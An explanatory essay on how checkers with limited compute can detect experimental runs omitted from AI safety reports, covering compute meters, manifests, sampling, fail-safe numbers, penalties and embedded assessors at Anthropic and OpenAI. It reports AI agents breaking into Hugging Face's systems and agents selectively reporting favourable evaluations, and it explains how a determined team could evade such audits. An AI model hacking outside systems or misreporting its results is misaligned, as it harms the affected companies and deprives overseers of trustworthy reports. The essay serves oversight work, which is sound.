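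Idle time causes the opposite problem, because it makes an honest account look incomplete. If a team reserves eight GPUs for a weekend and never uses them, a meter that counts reserved time adds 384 GPU-hours to the total, enough for seven runs. The checker can use a power record to confirm that the machines were idle, because an idle A100 draws far less power than a busy one. Kimpson and colleagues measured between 63 and 96 watts for an idle A100. The manifest should list idle reservations so the checker can compare them with the power record.

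Inefficient code also enlarges the remainder if the checker estimates each run's GPU time from the number of operations it should need. A program that spends half its time waiting for data may take 100 GPU-hours to do 50 GPU-hours of work. Re-running the same program on the same kind of machine shows whether inefficiency explains the difference, because the delay should recur. A re-run can't show how long a crashed or abandoned job ran before it stopped, so the checker still needs the scheduler's record for those jobs.

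Some experiments use almost none of the producer's own computing, because a researcher can pay to send test questions to a model that runs on another company's machines. The price usually depends on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At $10 per million tokens, an evaluation with 500 questions that each use 1,000 tokens costs $5. If the team runs it 20 times and reports only the best result, the extra $95 could easily go unnoticed in a monthly bill. The provider's log of individual requests would be more useful than the bill, if the provider keeps one and the producer agrees to share it.

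Re-analysing existing results uses even less computing. A laptop could calculate all six versions of the earlier analysis of evasive answers in under a second, so measuring computing use would not reveal any that a team tried and left out. Baker and colleagues favour accounting for computing because advanced AI chips are specialised and take up a lot of space, which makes them easier to track than data or algorithms. Choosing which answers to count does not require such chips, so tracking them would not reveal that choice.

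## How should a checker with little computing power divide its effort?

A checker with little computing power should start with the comparisons that need only records and leave re-runs until last. Comparing records can reveal missing runs, which repeating the reported runs cannot do. It also takes about the same effort whether each run used 50 GPU-hours or 50,000.

In the invented example, the team made 60 runs and reported the 40 that succeeded, and the checker has enough computing power to repeat ten. The table gives one possible order of work. The staff times are rough guesses for a project of this size.

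| Step | What the producer has to provide | Checker's staff time | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect the plan, the manifest, the meter reading and a list of stored files | Copies, or access to the systems that hold them | Half a day | None |
| 2. Compare the plan and the manifest with the report | Explanations for any gaps | One day | None |
| 3. Compare the manifest with the project's meter | Scheduler records and bills | One day | None |
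| 4. Pick stored files at random and look for them on the manifest | Access to the storage system | Half a day | Almost none |
| 5. Repeat ten runs with new seeds | Code, data and the original model | Two days | 500 GPU-hours |

The checker collects everything in the first step because the team learns that an audit has begun when the checker asks for the manifest. If the checker requests the file list a week later, the team has had a week to delete files.

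The second step may settle the matter, because if the plan or the manifest lists all 60 runs, the checker learns within a day that the report leaves out 20. If the team replies that some of the 20 were faulty, the checker can reserve one or two re-runs for those, with the fault corrected.

If the plan and the manifest both list only 40 runs, the meter still shows 1,100 GPU-hours that those runs do not explain. The checker can also use this remainder to decide how thoroughly to search the stored files. A remainder of 100 GPU-hours would be enough for only two more runs, but 1,100 justifies matching every file with the manifest.

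A checker should mainly re-run the results that the conclusion most depends on. Suppose deception fell by 3 points in 32 of the reported runs and by 18 points in the other 8, which all used the same mix of training examples. The average drop is 6 points, but it would be only 3 without those 8 runs. A checker with enough computing power for ten re-runs could repeat six of the 8 and choose the other four at random from the remaining 32. If checkers repeated only the most striking results, a team could safely misreport the rest.

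At $2 per GPU-hour, ten re-runs cost $1,000, which may be less than the cost of the staff time. For small experiments, there are often too few people who can read the records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of the agents they used was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If a checker compares lists first, they need to read full logs only for the runs that look odd.

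### Fix the manifest before choosing the sample

The checker should choose which files and runs to examine only after the team can no longer change the manifest. Suppose the team has left 20 of its 60 runs off the manifest, and the checker asks for five files while the team can still edit it. On average, fewer than two of the five will belong to unlisted runs, so the team can add entries for those, pass the test and keep the other 18 or so hidden. If the manifest is already fixed, a request for five files has an 88% chance of exposing the omission.

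The team fixes the manifest by giving the checker its hash. The checker then draws the sample using a random number that neither side could have known beforehand, such as the result of a public lottery held after the checker receives the hash. This also protects the checker from being accused of picking the weakest results.

For re-runs, too, the team should hand over its code and data before it learns which results the checker will repeat and with which seeds.

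### What if nobody can verify the list?

A checker who cannot confirm that the list of runs is complete can still re-run a particular recipe with new seeds to test whether it works under the stated conditions. These re-runs cannot show whether the method works in most settings. A claim that no model ever attempted sabotage is even harder to support, because one omitted run could refute it.

Sometimes a checker is right to give no verdict. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Scheming research*, a page listing the evaluator's work.

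Rosenthal, whose 1979 paper gave the file-drawer effect its name, proposed calculating how many omitted results it would take to overturn a finding. Give each result a standardised score Z, its distance from zero in standard errors. The combined score of k independent results is ΣZ/√k. If X omitted results have scores that average zero, adding them leaves the sum unchanged, and the combined score falls to ΣZ/√(k + X). It reaches 1.645, the 5% threshold for a one-sided test, when

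X = (ΣZ)² / 2.706 − k.

This is the *fail-safe number*. The constant 2.706 is 1.645 squared. For ten results, each with Z = 2, the fail-safe number is 20²/2.706 − 10, or about 138. Rosenthal suggested treating a finding as secure if the number exceeded 5k + 10, where k is the number of results. Here that threshold is 60.

The weak point is the assumption that omitted results average zero. If a team drops runs because they were disappointing, the dropped runs will average less than zero. Even when a method does nothing, the results that remain after removing those above 1.645 average about −0.11.

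| Average Z of the omitted results | Omitted results needed to overturn ten results with Z = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 138 |
| −0.11 | 59 |
| −0.5 | 22 |
| −1 | 13 |

The fail-safe number also relies on omitted results being hard to produce. In 1979, people would have had to carry out each of 138 unpublished studies themselves. An AI agent could run 200 evaluations of a useless method overnight for about $1,000, at the earlier estimate of $5 each. About ten would pass the 5% threshold by luck, with an average Z of about 2.06. If the agent reported only those ten, their fail-safe number would be about 147, which would look reassuring even though the agent had left out 190 evaluations.

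A *worst-case bound* is more useful because it uses the maximum possible number of unlisted runs. In the invented example, if the team used no unmetered machines, the meter reading allows for at most 22 unlisted runs. The true success rate is then between 65% (if all 22 failed) and 100% (if all 22 succeeded).

To bound an average, the checker also has to assume a limit on how badly a run can go. Let n be the number of listed runs, M their average drop in deception, U the number of unlisted runs that would fit and b the largest plausible rise in deception. The average drop across all the runs is then at least

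(nM − Ub) / (n + U).

With M at 6 points and b at 5, this gives (240 − 110)/62, or 2.1 points. The average drop would disappear only if deception had risen by an average of 10.9 points in the 22 unlisted runs. The checker should base b on re-runs under changed conditions rather than on the worst run on the team's list, since the team may have removed the worst runs.

Without a meter, U has no known limit, so the lower bound on the success rate falls towards zero and the checker can vouch only for the runs it examined.

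### What outside assessors could see in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. An assessor following the order of work above would need to see the company's scheduler records, computing totals and unreported experiments.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would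 with a colleague who works on alignment risks, the risks that a model won't do what its developers intend.

None of those exclusions covers failed experiments, scheduler records or computing totals, but the terms that CNA and Clubic report do not guarantee them either. METR has evidently seen some computing figures. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, describes a METR study based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data. METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the reason for the company's faster progress, which would be hard to do without such figures. However, company-wide totals would not reveal 20 small runs missing from one project.

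OpenAI's agreements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they may see, depending on the assessment, including model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. Scheduler records and computing totals are not on the list, but it gives examples and may not be exhaustive.

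The table compares the published terms and press accounts of them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of OpenAI's terms.

| Assessor | Access to unreported experiments | Scheduler records | Computing totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Likely, through internal systems, but no explicit promise | Not mentioned | Some figures, judging by METR's study |
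| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, "relevant" evaluation results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected evaluations and many transcripts of past runs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to models and systems, without details | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

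METR can set its own priorities within its one training run and may find failures that OpenAI's tests missed, but even a thorough search of that run cannot show how many others there were. Transluce has a similar problem. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of "select" evaluations, starting in early December. If OpenAI selects them, Transluce will be sampling from a list that OpenAI wrote. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. An assessor could use that right to ask for the scheduler log and report OpenAI's response.

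Employees know what they tried, so a checker can also learn about missing runs by asking them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessor Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. A complaint there about a failed experiment could lead a checker to an unlogged run. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

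The terms may still change. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October, METR made its own proposal, which according to CNA asked companies to allow private staff interviews and to be open about limits on access. Mother Jones reports that METR also wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. That access would probably include the scheduler.

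### What withheld evidence can change

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's safety reports by reading documents. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had evidence that included five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such evidence is useful for testing an argument, but a reviewer who relies on the company's documents can easily miss an experiment that none of them mentions.

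In that review, METR tried to mark the places where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. Such marks are valuable because withholding evidence can mislead readers in the same way as omitting runs. Suppose a company tests its monitoring system ten times and publishes the seven successes, but withholds the three failures because attackers could exploit them. The reason may be good, but readers of the public version will think the monitoring is better than it is unless someone, such as an assessor who has also seen the failures, warns them.

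An open redaction is less misleading than a silent omission because readers know that something is missing. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing its contents. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

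These rights do not restore the missing evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that METR's study of Anthropic's progress has redactions, including some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report will omit them even if it includes every other finding. The full version will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

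Companies could protect their secrets and still let assessors publish a few numbers. Reporting that a project included 60 runs, of which the company disclosed 40, reveals nothing about how the team trains its models. Anthropic considers information about its computing commercially sensitive, but an assessor could report that the listed runs account for 97% of a project's computing without giving the total. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four AI companies, includes a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. A similar statement about the completeness of the list of runs would help readers more than a general assurance that the assessors had good access.

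### Small laboratories and penalties

Embedding assessors in a company is expensive. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. A university group with three researchers cannot do anything comparable, and a rule requiring that would leave safety research mostly to the large companies.

The first four steps take much less effort, about three days of a checker's time in the example. They can be easier in a small laboratory, which has fewer runs and often uses a university cluster whose operators already keep a job log. A fair rule would depend on the claim. A group presenting an early idea could publish only its run list, while a company that uses an experiment to justify releasing a model should also give a checker its meter readings and stored files.

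Cheap checks also make severe penalties less necessary. Suppose omitting failures is worth G to a team, and a team that the checker catches loses that gain and pays a further penalty P. If the checker catches an omission with probability p, omission stops paying when

P > G × (1 − p) / p.

If the checker examines every project and has an 88% chance of finding the omission, a penalty of 14% of G is enough. If it can examine only one project in ten, that chance falls to about 9% and the penalty has to be more than ten times G.

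A checker can penalize a team without fining it, by refusing to endorse the result or by publishing the number of unlisted runs, and a regulator can disregard the evidence. Penalties should be light for a team that declares a forgotten run before the audit and heavier for one that lets the checker find it. If the penalties are the same, anyone who remembers a missing run has a reason to keep quiet and delete the files.

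### Careless teams and determined ones

A team determined to hide its failures can defeat this whole sequence of checks by first doing all 60 runs on rented machines, for about $6,000, then registering and repeating only the 40 that succeeded. The plan, manifest, meter and stored files would all agree, and re-runs with new seeds might succeed too. To catch the team, a checker would need to find the payment for the rented machines, talk to someone who knew, or happen to try the missing settings. One or two of the ten re-runs are therefore worth keeping for conditions that the report does not cover.

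Most of the selection described so far took no such effort. Most of the researchers Franco and colleagues questioned had given up on their null results or moved on to other work. Owen and Bye's AI agents fished for results in transcripts that anyone running the experiment could read. Even at Ava, where analysts discarded unfavourable drug tests, inspectors found traces in an activity log and a recycle bin. Comparing records would catch much of this selection, and knowing that a checker will compare them should discourage some of it.

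However, investigators know about these cases because the people or agents involved left evidence. Those who hid their selection well would be missing from any such collection. So the examples show that careless selection happens, but not that deliberate concealment is rare.

A clean audit is less reassuring when the producer has more to gain from hiding runs. Suppose that 30% of teams omit runs carelessly and 2% conceal them skilfully, and that the checks catch 90% of the careless teams and none of the concealers. A clean audit then lowers the chance that a team has omitted runs from 32% to about 7%. If the stakes are high enough that 20% of teams conceal runs and only 10% are careless, a clean audit lowers that chance only from 30% to about 23%. In the second case, re-running another ten reported results would help less than interviewing staff privately and searching the company's payments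 for unmetered computing.
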